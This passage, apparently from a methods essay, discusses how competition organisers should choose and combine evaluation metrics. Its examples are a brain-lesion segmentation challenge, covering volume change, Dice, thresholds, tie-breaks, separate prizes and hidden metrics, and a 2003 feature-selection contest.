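The last column of the earlier table now matters most. Missing nine small lesions changes the volume by only 8%, while outlines that cover 70% of each lesion lose 30%, so the prediction that was best for the neurologist is now among the worst. The weighted error count moves to the supplementary results. Whole-scan Dice, rejected before, becomes a useful check, because a method can get the volume exactly right with every mark in the wrong place. Metrics Reloaded likewise recommends adding a volume metric to overlap and boundary metrics when volume matters. Reinke and colleagues note that clinicians often prefer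 simple measures of this kind, such as liver volume.

Because the trial measures growth, the organisers should score the error in the change in volume between scans, rather than the error in each volume. Suppose a patient's lesions grow from 10 to 11 millilitres. A method that always underestimates volume by 30% gives 7.0 and then 7.7, which is the correct growth of 10%. A method with errors of only 5% could overestimate the first volume and underestimate the second, giving 10.5 and then 10.45. The second method has the smaller error on both volumes but misses the growth.

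A third version of the question is whether a scan shows any new lesion. Metrics Reloaded uses this as a worked example and recommends expected cost, F-beta, average precision and the Brier score. The answer is a yes or no with a stated probability, so none of these metrics assesses lesion outlines.

### The case for a single number

Reinke and colleagues observe that in athletics, a runner's time measures exactly what spectators want to know. With a single score, challenge teams similarly know what to aim for, readers can compare results from year to year, and organisers have fewer opportunities to influence the outcome. Every additional metric requires decisions about weights, units and ties, and organisers who make these decisions after seeing the entries can choose the winner, even unintentionally.

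Maier-Hein and colleagues nevertheless recommend several complementary metrics, because one metric can rarely cover everything a medical task requires. Reinke and colleagues argue that an overlap metric and a boundary metric together give a full picture, since the first ignores shape and the second can overlook holes. That claim is too strong for the lesion challenge, where a method could score well on both metrics over a whole scan and still miss lesions. Pavão's separate objection to single scores is that organisers who rely on one when they could have used many others are, in effect, picking a judge at random and letting that judge decide.

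This objection is strong when organisers pick a metric out of habit, but much weaker for the weighted error count, which combines two kinds of error into one number. That count is based on a specific decision and on how serious neurologists said each kind of error is. A single number works well when users agree on how serious the errors are, but when they disagree, any single number favours some users over others. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about computing, where different communities need different benchmarks to judge the performance that matters to them.

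Evidence from contests partly supports using a panel of metrics. In the CrossMoDA challenge, combining Dice with a surface distance gave a more stable ranking than either did alone. But adding a metric achieves little if the scoring formula cancels its effect, as it did with the error term in the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge. The 2026 winner, scored on a panel of six metrics, still predicted far too many changed genes.

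### Compromises between one metric and many

Organisers can rank by one metric and require a minimum standard on others. In the lesion challenge, the winner would be the entry with the fewest weighted errors among those that marked no more than one false lesion per stable patient and reached an NSD of 0.8 on the larger lesions. Teams keep a clear target but cannot completely ignore the other aspects of performance. The drawback is that a tiny difference can disqualify an entry, since one with 1.01 false lesions per patient would be excluded while one with 0.99 could win. The organisers can reduce this problem by excluding only entries that fail in at least 95% of the resampled test sets. They should also check that the standard is achievable, for instance by confirming that the second expert would meet it.

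Another compromise uses secondary metrics only when the main one cannot separate two entries. Pavão describes a 2003 contest in which teams had to classify data using as few of the available variables as possible. The organisers compared every pair of entries on each of five datasets:

1. If a significance test showed that one entry made fewer errors, it scored 1 and its rival −1.
2. If not, the entry that used fewer variables won, as long as the relative difference was more than 5%.
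3. If the entries were still tied, the winner was the one that had selected fewer "probes", meaningless variables that the organisers had planted in the data.

Adding up these points gives a complete ranking, although, as with mean rank, a new entrant can reverse the order of two others. The influence of the secondary metrics also depends on the size of the test set. With enough data, even a trivial difference in errors would be statistically significant, and an entry with a slightly lower error would beat one that needed a tenth as many variables.

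Separate prizes avoid the need to combine metrics. The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by speed and the Green500 ranks them by energy efficiency, so nobody has to weigh one against the other. The lesion challenge could offer one prize for finding lesions and another for measuring growth, with a separate submission for each. This suits users with different needs, but it divides the teams' attention. It also makes it more likely that a team will win a prize by luck, so each prize needs its own stability check.

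Organisers could also keep some metrics secret until the contest ends. Teams can't tune their methods to a metric they don't know about, so a hidden metric helps to show whether gains on the public score reflect a broader improvement. Awarding prizes on it would be unfair, though, because no prediction is ideal for every metric and teams would have to guess which one to optimise for. It would also give organisers back the discretion that a published score removes. They can limit that risk by lodging a dated copy of the hidden metric with an outside body before launch and using the metric only in the final report. The metric stays secret for only one edition, since teams in the next will have read the report.
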